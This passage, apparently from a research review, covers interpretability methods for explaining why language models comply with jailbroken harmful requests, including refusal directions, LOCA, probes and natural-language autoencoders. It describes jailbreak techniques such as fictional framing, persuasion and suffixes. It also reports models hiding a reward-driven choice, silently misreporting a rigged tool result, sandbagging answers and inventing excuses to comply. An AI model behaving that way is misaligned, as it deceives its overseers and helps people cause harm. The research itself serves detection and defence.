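where h is the activation at the last token of the request, each μ is the average activation of one group, and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way. If the two cosines at a layer were 0.70 and 0.55, that layer would contribute 0.15, and a positive total means that the request looks harmful to the model. The refusal score works the same way with the last marker and with groups of refused and accepted requests.

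This resemblance is only a correlation, so the team also steered the models. Steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions caused refusals, the team devised a test in which they should have opposite effects. After each request they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that is merely inclined to refuse should answer "No", while one that represents the request as harmful should answer "Certainly".

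| Request | Answer without steering | After a change along the harmfulness direction | After a change along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room | "No" | Moves to "Certainly" when pushed towards harmful | Mostly stays "No" when pushed towards refusal |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Moves to "No" when pushed towards harmless | Mostly stays "Certainly" when pushed away from refusal |

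This is good causal evidence that the two directions have different functions. It means a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness score almost unchanged.

The two scores show whether the model failed to register the burglary or registered it and complied anyway, two of the four candidate explanations for the lock request. Both occur with real jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a detector on successful jailbreaks, and its detection rate is the share in which the model still registered harm.

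| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Prompt templates | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive rewording | 42% | 65% | 75% |

Persuasion often lowered the harmfulness score itself, while the other types mostly left it high. The exact shares depend on a cut-off at zero, which the team chose for simplicity, and the models are now old. The separation between harmfulness and refusal may also explain why Doda's probes detected harm in the middle of a jailbreak but no longer did by the last token. If the end of the prompt mainly encodes refusal, probes are less likely to detect harm there.

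A low refusal score explains little by itself. Saying that the model complied because its refusal signal was weak is close to saying that it complied because it was about to comply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that decline factual questions. Pushing along the refusal direction controlled the opening words of the answer, but in one group of 30 prompts, a judge counted only 30% of the answers as refusals even with the strongest push. The direction shows where the model commits to refusing, so the operator still needs to find what made that commitment fail earlier in the computation.

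### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looks for the internal cause of compliance in a single conversation. Its method, LOCA, starts from a jailbreak that worked and the plain version of the same request, which the model refused. It searches for the fewest changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that make the model refuse again.

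1. The software pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, and repeats or skips tokens where the lengths differ.
2. It takes a list of candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Each concept is a direction v, and many have labels written by a language model.
3. For every token and concept, it estimates what would happen if the jailbreak's value on that concept were the same as the plain request's. The aim is to bring the model's prediction for the first token of its answer closer to what it was when the model refused.
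4. It makes the most promising change, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

If h_j is the jailbreak's activation, h_o is the matching activation from the plain request, and v has length 1, each change is

h′ = h_j + ((h_o − h_j)·v) v

Suppose the concept is "harmful request", with a value of 0.5 in the jailbreak and 2.0 in the plain version. The change adds 1.5 along the concept's direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Both values come from real prompts, which makes this a fairer test than steering at an arbitrary strength.

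On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of 6 to 8 changes in early layers. On two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B, it needed 9 to 12. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 changes. Both methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at the start. LOCA also did worse when the experimenters made it do the same. LOCA takes about seven seconds to find 20 changes, so an operator could run it on an individual alert.

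In Kumar and Ahuja's worked example, Llama had complied with a disguised request about acquiring illegal firearms. Strengthening one concept and weakening another in a middle layer was enough to make it refuse. The strengthened concept is active on requests for violence, sexual content or illegal acts, and the weakened one is active on harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed the model's usual response to harmful requests and had made this one resemble a programming task.

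The same request was much harder to explain at an early layer, where LOCA needed five changes. These involved concepts labelled as generic text, newsletters and website cookies, and chemical companies (twice). The last change *strengthened* a concept for harmless questions, and the model refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that concept. The changes caused the predicted answer to change, but nobody could turn them into a sensible reason. LOCA's explanations take their wording from concept labels, which can misdescribe what a detector responds to.

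Another weakness is that LOCA mostly measures success by whether the first token of the answer matches the first token of the refusal. In 10% of eligible cases on Llama, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word, so the method had almost no difference to work with. Pairing the tokens of the two requests at random also worked about as well, which Kumar and Ahuja find counterintuitive. They suspect that most tokens of a plainly harmful request carry the same safety information. If so, the changes may do little more than add a general signal of harm, and an operator shouldn't infer much from which words are paired.

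The search also covers a vast number of combinations, since Llama's dictionary has over 100,000 concepts and a jailbreak may have hundreds of tokens. Several quite different sets of changes might restore refusal equally well. LOCA performs what Che and Li call removal. It would be useful to run installation too, by copying the same few values from the jailbreak into the plain request and seeing whether the model then complies.

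### Whether jailbreaks share a cause

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, an operator wouldn't need a separate explanation for each one. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using 10,800 attempts covering 35 types of attack and 300 harmful requests. For five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

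On new examples of attack types from the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The team then retrained the probes, leaving out one of the ten most successful attack types at a time. Mean accuracy on the omitted type was typically under 70% and often below the 50% expected from guessing, except for the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. A probe that does worse than guessing has learned a pattern that accompanies success in the training attacks but failure in the new one. An explanation that fits the jailbreaks a developer has collected may therefore be false for a new type.

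Kirch and colleagues also shifted the model's activations in the directions their probes associated with jailbreak success or failure, and compliance rose or fell accordingly. Changes guided by a small neural network worked more reliably than those guided by a linear probe, so some of the relevant information may not lie along a single direction. They acknowledge that jailbreaks might still share a cause that their probes couldn't detect.

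*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, suggests nearly the opposite, that diverse jailbreaks exploit a common mechanism. A vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks could be used to make quite different classes less effective.

The two findings can both be true, because different jailbreaks may have different causes but all weaken the same refusal signal. A vector that strengthens this signal would then work against all of them, while a probe could still learn features specific to each type. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the directions for harmfulness varied between categories such as violence and fraud much more than the directions for refusal did. If so, the weakened refusal signal explains the least about why a particular jailbreak worked, because it is present whenever any jailbreak works.

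### The harm-pressure study

The most complete account of a mechanism in this area comes from a small experiment on multiple-choice questions. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. They then added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm. The model picked wrong answers instead of refusing openly, and its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

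The evidence counts against two possible explanations for this. The first is that the threatening context made the model believe the wrong option was true. Goel and colleagues checked a feature that is active on correct answers, and in about 93% of cases it was still stronger on the correct option. The second is that the model selected the right option as usual and something in a late layer reversed the choice. That would have left the selection step intact, but the step was disrupted.

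The selection step uses attention. For each pair of tokens, the model computes a score, which is the dot product of a query (a vector from the later token) and a key (a vector from the earlier one). A higher score lets more information pass from the earlier token to the later one. Because the score is a dot product, it splits into a sum of contributions, one for each pairing of a query feature with a key feature. Normally, a "need an answer" feature in the query and a "correct answer" feature in the key together raise the score of the correct option.

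The harmful statement adds a second contribution, which lowers the score. It comes from a feature in the query that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", together with features in the keys that detect harm. With invented numbers, the correct option's score might fall from 4 to 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and the wrong one's from 1 to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The model then picks the wrong option because its score is slightly higher.

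They tested this account by suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature, which raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads, the parts of a layer that compute these scores, had the same effect. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answers, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm in many layers, so changing one feature may not be enough. They also found interactions with parts of the activation that their features don't capture.

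This explanation is much better than the roughly true "the model noticed harmful intent and withheld the answer" because it identifies the step that fails, rules out two plausible alternatives and predicts what an intervention will do. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Their study also concerns withholding, the reverse of compliance. A jailbreak might work by keeping the same feature inactive, but the study doesn't test this.

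Some causes would be hard to find in any list of reasons because they aren't in the request. One is the pressure to finish a sentence grammatically. Another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread traced a refusal word by word and found that this pressure helped to keep the model refusing once it had written "I do not provide". In a partly successful jailbreak, the same pressure had kept the model complying until the end of its sentence.

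### Steering with an edited explanation

A verbalizer's text could pass the causal test if changing what the text describes produced the behaviour we would predict from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a way to try this with an NLA, because its second model turns English back into activations.

1. The verbalizer describes an activation h in a text z.
2. The experimenters edit the text to get z′, for example by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse".
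3. The reconstructor turns both texts into activations, and the difference between them is Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z).
4. The software adds this difference to the target model's activation at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The researchers first used the couplet about the carrot, in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit" before starting the second line. Throughout the explanation, they replaced the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". When they applied this edit strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

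The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA's explanations, so the experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steered at the single token where the idea was strongest. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The edit added nothing about choosing odd numbers, which suggests that the steering altered something the model uses to choose.

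Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this second result is fragile. Whether Opus gives an even number depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

In a stricter version of the rabbit experiment, the team replaced the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text, and Opus's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently led to "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, but there the team used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A description can therefore be right about the plan and still come from a layer where changing the activation has little effect on the output.

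Both experiments show that edited English can be converted into a vector with roughly the expected effect. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer had identified the cause, since somebody could probably have written both versions of the text by hand and obtained a similar vector. A useful control would be to edit a claim that ought not to matter. For example, changing the colour of the invented white jacket in the carrot explanation should not affect the rhyme.

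### The misreported tool result

An operator can also treat the text as a hypothesis and test it with another method. In an audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the team interpreted this as the model registering the mismatch, with no sign of a plan to deceive.

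They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The graph contained features for numbers ending in 91, which were active while the model was still reading the sum. It also showed that the final answer drew on both the earlier calculation and the tool's result, but more strongly on the calculation. This independent estimate of causes supports the text's account of where the answer came from in this one conversation, but it doesn't settle whether "deception" was a fair word for what followed.

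### An experiment on harmful compliance

None of these tests of verbalizer text involves harmful compliance. A rhyme, an odd number and a sum are also easier cases, because each has a definite outcome and few plausible causes. The following experiment would be much closer to the operator's problem.

1. A team collects several hundred requests that the target model refuses when they are plain and complies with when they are disguised, with many kinds of disguise.
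2. At the moment the compliance probe fires, a verbalizer explains each case. Someone records the reason it gives, such as "because of the fictional frame", before anyone intervenes.
3. The team measures the named factor's natural values on other pairs of prompts that differ only in that factor. In the original run, it then sets the factor to the value it has when the frame is absent.
4. The model writes many complete answers with and without the change, and a judge counts the refusals.

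The controls matter as much as the intervention. The team should make one equally large change to a factor that is present but not named by the verbalizer, and another equally large change along a random direction. It should also test the reason a language model guesses when given only the transcript. Finally, it should apply every change to harmless stories, because an intervention that makes the model refuse everything doesn't isolate a reason for complying.

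If changing the factor the verbalizer named cut compliance from 90% to 20%, while changing a plausible factor it didn't name cut compliance only to 80%, the verbalizer would be identifying causes. If both changes cut compliance to 50%, it would be listing things the model represents without distinguishing the ones that cause compliance. If neither change had any effect, the team would still have to run the installation test before rejecting the explanation. A request that is both a story and a plea from a locksmith might succeed with either factor alone, so changing only one would make no difference.

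## Whether the text adds anything to reading the conversation

An operator usually has the conversation in front of her. If someone who had read only that conversation would have written the same explanation, she learns nothing new from the verbalizer, even if the explanation is true. Testing a cause takes a lot of work, so she may want to check this first.

### How a verbalizer could explain the lock request from the text alone

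An activation encodes much of the text before it, so a verbalizer can recover that text and guess from it why the model was about to comply. On the lock request, this might happen as follows.

1. The activation from the last token carries traces of a short story, a neighbour on holiday, a front door and a demand for accurate detail about the lock. The verbalizer recovers most of this.
2. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and its training text included many accounts of people using fiction to get round a chatbot's refusals.
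3. It writes: "The model is complying because the request is framed as fiction."

A capable chatbot given only the transcript would probably give much the same reason, and that reason could be correct. But the verbalizer might have written the same sentence if the model had complied because it represented the user as a locksmith, since the request would have had the same wording.

Researchers call this text inversion. Bauer and colleagues consider it a major obstacle to evaluating oracles, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text can score as well as one that reports what the model computed. NLAs may have the same problem. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Audrey Anurin found that the released NLAs mostly summarize their input. One model's reconstructor could still use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, although the swap lost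 the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Such transfer would be surprising if the explanations mainly described something peculiar to one model.

### Withholding the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They examined both Patchscopes, the patching method that needs no training, and the trained decoder of Pan and colleagues. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, and in the main tests each served as both target and verbalizer.

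Li and colleagues started with a benchmark from earlier papers on these methods. The target model processes a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Other questions ask which sport an athlete plays or which constellation a star belongs to. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, without the activations. On Llama, the trained decoder averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only control 64%. On Ministral, the text-only control scored 68% and the decoder 61%.

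A second control tested whether the original text can be reconstructed from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into the text that produced them. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, again averaging about 64%. Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate, and answers based on it matched Patchscopes on only about half of the question types. An NLA also receives a single activation, so it may recover the gist of a request but not every word.

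These controls show that a high score on this benchmark is no evidence against the decoder having worked by inversion, though they don't prove that it did. Li and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can show whether an activation has lost information about the input, but not whether the model has added any.

### Whose knowledge the verbalizer reports

A verbalizer also has knowledge of its own. To separate this from the target model's knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, then asked the verbalizers for details such as those people's countries and favourite foods. When the countries and foods were also invented, both methods scored zero on every question, even though the target had learned the facts.

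Another version shuffled real countries and foods, so a person's name no longer gave a clue to them. The verbalizers' answers matched the stereotypes suggested by the names better than they matched what the target had learned.

Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, training the verbalizer but not the target on information about the invented people. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned should have scored about zero. The trained decoder gave answers from its own training 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

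The same thing could happen with the lock request. A verbalizer that would treat the fictional frame as an excuse may report that the target does too. The verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target, so this report may often be right, but only because the two models are alike. Using a different model as the verbalizer would help to separate its judgement from the target's. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored 20% or less on every type of question.

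The zero scores probably understate what newer verbalizers can do. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles had much more training and answered some questions about invented people correctly, though they missed most of the facts. Li and colleagues also worked mainly with factual questions and 8-billion-parameter models, so their results don't show how well a verbalizer can report a model's judgement of a request.

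### Substituting another run of the same conversation

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour instead of facts. Its monitors answer only yes or no, so the results show what information the activations contain, but not whether a verbalizer would put it into prose.

The main task concerned sycophancy. Four target models read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether its author was in the wrong, while the user hinted at one answer. When a model followed the hint, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a LoRA adapter that became active only after the conversation ended, so it could use the target's activations from the whole conversation without affecting the answer.

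To measure how much the original activations mattered, Oldfield and colleagues trained other monitors on activations from three substitute runs. In these runs, the same target model processed either a paraphrase of the anecdote, the exact conversation packed into a single message, or the exact conversation after a system prompt explaining that it was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The table gives the AUROC for each monitor and for a score that needs no training, which is the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers in the original run.

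| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Conversation packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Margin between the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations gave the best predictions for every model, but they beat the best substitute by at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B the gain was 0.004, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

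In a second task, the target reviewed a proposed software change, and an injected note told it to accept the change. The monitor had to predict whether the target would have rejected the change without the note. For the two models tested, the original activations improved on the best substitute by about 0.01. For Gemma-4-12B, the simple margin scored slightly higher than any trained monitor, though this difference could also be chance.

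The gain was often larger on the 13% to 17% of test anecdotes where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint. All the predictors did worse on these cases, but the monitors trained on the original activations still did best. The model seems to have been close to giving either answer in these cases, with small details of wording deciding which. The same may be true when a jailbreak only just succeeds.

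In all three substitutes, the monitor still used activations from the target model. The study shows that rerunning a conversation is nearly as good as having saved the original activations, which is useful to an operator who didn't save them. It doesn't include a separate model that reads only the text, so the small average gain doesn't show that activations add almost nothing to the transcript.

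The margin between the two answers is some evidence that looking inside the model helps. The transcript doesn't contain the margin, yet on the anecdotes it predicted the model's behaviour much better than asking the model did (0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.64 to 0.80). But with software changes, it was barely better than guessing for Qwen3-14B. Oldfield and colleagues also cite recent experiments by Karvonen and others in which access to activations didn't improve predictions.

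### What a transcript can settle

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a way to work out in advance where activations could help. A transcript settles a claim if the claim is true of every run of any model that could have produced that transcript. The transcript of the lock request settles the claim that the user asked for a story, but not the claim that the model took the user for a locksmith, because two models could process the same words and represent the user differently.

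If an operator already has the transcript, the activations can help her only with claims the transcript doesn't settle. A verbalizer that receives only the activations can do worse than a reader of the transcript, even on simple facts, because the activations may have lost details of the conversation.

The argument assumes a perfect reader. A real operator might overlook a sentence in a long conversation that settles the question. A verbalizer could point it out to her, but so could a language model reading the transcript. Even when the transcript doesn't settle whether a claim is true, the claim may be easy to guess. Suppose a model complied with 100 requests like the one about the lock, and the fictional frame outweighed the harm in 80 of them. Anyone who always gave that reason would be right 80% of the time without examining any activations.

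The table applies the distinction to the four candidate reasons for complying with the lock request.

| Candidate reason | What the transcript settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model registered no harm | The request describes entering a neighbour's house | Whether the model represented this as harmful |
| The fictional frame outweighed the harm | The user asked for a story | Whether the model registered the harm, and whether the frame made the difference |
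| The model took the user for someone with a right to open the door | Whether the user claimed such a right | Whether the model represented the user that way |
| The model took the conversation for a test | Whether the conversation contains obvious signs of a test | Whether the model represented it as a test |

Activations could in principle help with all four, but a single activation may not be enough. It might show that the model represented both a burglary and a story without showing that the story outweighed the burglary, which depends on what happened over the whole run.

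People could guess all four of these reasons without activations, from the request and what they know about chatbots. A verbalizer therefore shows very little by naming one of them, unless it names the right one more often than a good reader of the transcript would.

### Information that never reaches the text

Defenders of verbalizers can point out that models hold information absent from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles sometimes named a secret word that the target model had learned in fine-tuning but never written. In a preliminary check, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to a model's activations or subtracted it. The monitors learned to tell which had been done, although the text contained no clue.

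Zhao and colleagues' results bear more directly on compliance. Some of the persuasive jailbreaks they tested worked even though the model's internal state still represented the request as harmful, while others worked when it no longer did. Someone who knew only that the user had relied on persuasion couldn't tell which had happened.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acted as it did. When Opus 4.6 chose even numbers because of a reward, it never mentioned the reward, and one of the models Chan and colleagues tested wrote that it shouldn't answer a request and then answered it. If a model replies without any written reasoning, the operator has no account of its reasons to check.

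There is less evidence that current verbalizers can recover such information from a model without a planted secret. The best evidence is a test by Bauer and colleagues in which an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change its line of reasoning. Given enough activations, the oracle did better than Qwen3-8B reading the full text. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger reader might have done better than the oracle. Bauer and colleagues accept that in many settings an operator could learn as much by reading the written reasoning. They expect oracles to be most useful where a model does a lot of computation without writing it down.

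Sceptics can also cite studies of related tools, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reviews. One study compared lie detectors across seven kinds of lie, and every detector did worst where the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie. In another, which used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, tools without access to the models' internals did better than tools with it, including activation oracles. Neither study examined why a model complied with a harmful request, but they suggest that current tools are weakest on the claims where activations could add most.

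### Models that argue themselves into complying

Sometimes the transcript already contains a reason. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open reasoning models whose developers had trained them further on harmless material such as maths and code. These models complied with 60% to 95% of 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, compared with under 5% for the models they were built from.

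The models often made up an excuse for the user in their written reasoning. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request implied this. Others treated the question as hypothetical or meant for a story. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find such excuses and checked its results against 250 examples they had labelled by hand. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed an excuse, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

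If a model wrote "Maybe the user is a locksmith" before answering the lock request, the operator could read the excuse herself. A verbalizer that mentioned a locksmith might only be repeating that sentence. The operator would still want to know whether the excuse affected the model's answer, and activations can help her find out.

Yong and Bach took 102 examples of reasoning from s1.1-7B, kept the reasoning before the excuse unchanged, and had the model rewrite the excuse until it was no longer an excuse. They measured the activations along one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm. The original excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9, while the replacement sentences hardly changed either.

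This is good evidence that the excuses altered the model's internal state, but the comparison didn't include the final answers. In another experiment, Yong and Bach used steering to increase the model's perceived harm just after the excuse, and the model refused more often. That supports the idea that perceived harm affects the answer, but it doesn't show how many of the excuses decided the outcome.

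A written excuse can also appear without having this effect. Yong and Bach trained a safer version of the model by adding examples of reasoning about safety, but about 37% of its safe answers still followed an excuse. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome was often settled before the written reasoning appeared to change direction, so some excuses may come too late to affect it.

For the remaining 40% to 80% of harmful answers, the transcript contained no excuse of this kind. A verbalizer would add more in these cases if it could identify why the model complied.

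### Controls for a fair test

A fair test would measure how much the verbalizer's text, when added to the transcript, improves a reader's explanation of why the model complied. It would need several controls.

- A strong language model should receive the full transcript, including any written reasoning, and the same kind of labelled examples that the verbalizer learned from. Comparing the verbalizer with a small, untrained reader would make it look better than it is.
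- In another condition, the same language model should receive the transcript with an explanation written from the text alone. If this helps as much as the verbalizer's explanation, the benefit comes from having a second opinion and not from the activations.
- An inversion model should reconstruct the conversation from the activations, and an ordinary language model should write an explanation from the reconstruction. A verbalizer that does no better may be relying on the recovered text.
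- Some cases should have identical transcripts but different internal states, so that nobody can tell them apart by reading the conversation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests creating such cases by steering. An experimenter could run the lock request twice, steering the model towards representing the user as a locksmith in one run and as a burglar in the other. Someone who read only the transcript would have to guess, and would be right half the time. If the verbalizer did reliably better, it would have to be using the activations.

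The experimenter would need independent evidence that the steering had worked, for instance from a judge who read the model's continuation of the conversation. She would also have to check that the steered activations were similar enough to those the verbalizer was trained on. Even then, a strong artificial vector might be much easier to detect than a judgement the model had formed by itself.

Li and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require steering. It uses inputs that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently when working as ordinary language models. For the lock request, the target might be a version that complies and the verbalizer might come from a version that refuses. The experimenter would ask the verbalizer how the request should be answered, with and without the target's activations. If the activations changed its answer from refusal to compliance, the verbalizer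 would probably be reading something about the target. If it still described a refusal, it would probably be reporting what it would have done itself.

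## Whether the claims in the text are true

An explanation can contain something the transcript doesn't and still be wrong. Suppose an NLA describes the lock request as "crime fiction about a burglar and a Yale lock; the model suspects a safety test". The operator can check the crime fiction and the Yale lock against the request, but not the suspicion, which would exist only in the model's activations. Researchers have directly counted false claims about the conversation, but they can test claims about what a model believes only indirectly.

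### How often NLAs misdescribe the conversation

Researchers call a fluent but false claim a confabulation. To study confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on web-like text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and judged whether the text supported them.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records had the right subject but included a false reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text.

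Claims that appeared at several tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the others. An operator can use the same signal, but the repetitions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and one verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer tends to invent a certain detail, it could produce the same false claim at every token.

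The Claude NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read both the source text and the explanation and labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. They left out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. For the last column, the same judge answered questions about the source text's topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties from the explanation alone.

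| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up | Questions answered correctly from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since a model may infer something the text doesn't state. But some of these claims are made up. One source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that his real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation had the right theme, but it gave three wrong names for him, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

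The last column shows that an explanation full of false details can still be informative, because many questions can be answered from the theme alone. Lek and colleagues also wrote harder questions that separate two similar texts, such as who lent a book to whom. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess between two answers, so its typical probability for the right answer was 50%. An explanation from an NLA late in training raised this to between 68% and 82%, depending on the target model. An explanation of the *other* text lowered it to between 8% and 20%. So the explanations carry some specific information, but a reader who trusts a wrong detail can be much worse off than one who has no explanation.

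Lek and colleagues disagree with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues about the effect of training. When they trained NLAs for three open models with the published recipe, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, by up to 11 percentage points. Their target models were probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, a different model wrote the summaries for their warm start, and they counted unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Neither result suggests that training an NLA for longer will make its claims truer.

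### The reconstructor as a claim checker

The operator might be able to use an NLA's reconstructor to check a single claim. For example, they could remove "Yale lock" from the explanation and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse. It should get worse if the claim reflects something in the activation.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this, true claims mattered more than false ones on average, but the results were so noisy that the reconstructor is at best a weak check on any one claim. Deleting a false claim also hurt the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text than when it was unrelated. The check is therefore somewhat biased toward plausible falsehoods, which an operator is least likely to notice on her own.

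Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced each with a false alternative instead of deleting it, and measured how much the reconstruction changed. Only about 2% of the replacements made a clear difference (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). Reconstruction still worked when he paraphrased the explanations but failed when he masked their content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of an explanation and hardly at all on its specific facts.

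Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a similar method detected it only 28% of the time. He also found a partial explanation for the verbalizer's errors. A probe on the same activations was about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the gist, which suggests that the activations lacked many of the details the verbalizer supplied.

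The reconstructor can rely on claims that are false. In all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on his template texts, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstructor depended on. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%, while true claims kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this kind of private code in the Claude NLAs and found little evidence of it, so it may be a product of Dingeto's artificial texts.

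### True accounts against false ones

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* contains the clearest test of whether reconstruction can separate truth from falsehood. The test used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations with chatbots. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several candidate explanations back into activations, and the explanation whose activation was closest to the original was selected.

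The right explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations, eight for each conversation. The experimenter then had another language model write altered versions of the right explanations, keeping nearly all the wording but changing one claim. One explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Its altered version replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and changed nothing else. A separate judge confirmed that each altered version used in the main analysis differed in meaning from the original.

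Against these rivals, the original explanation won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. Guessing would give 50%, so the distance from chance in standard errors is

(60.2 − 50) / 6.7 ≈ 1.5

Researchers usually want a gap of about 2 standard errors before they rule out chance. If the reconstructor had been guessing, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would turn up about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, which is compatible with no ability or a modest one.

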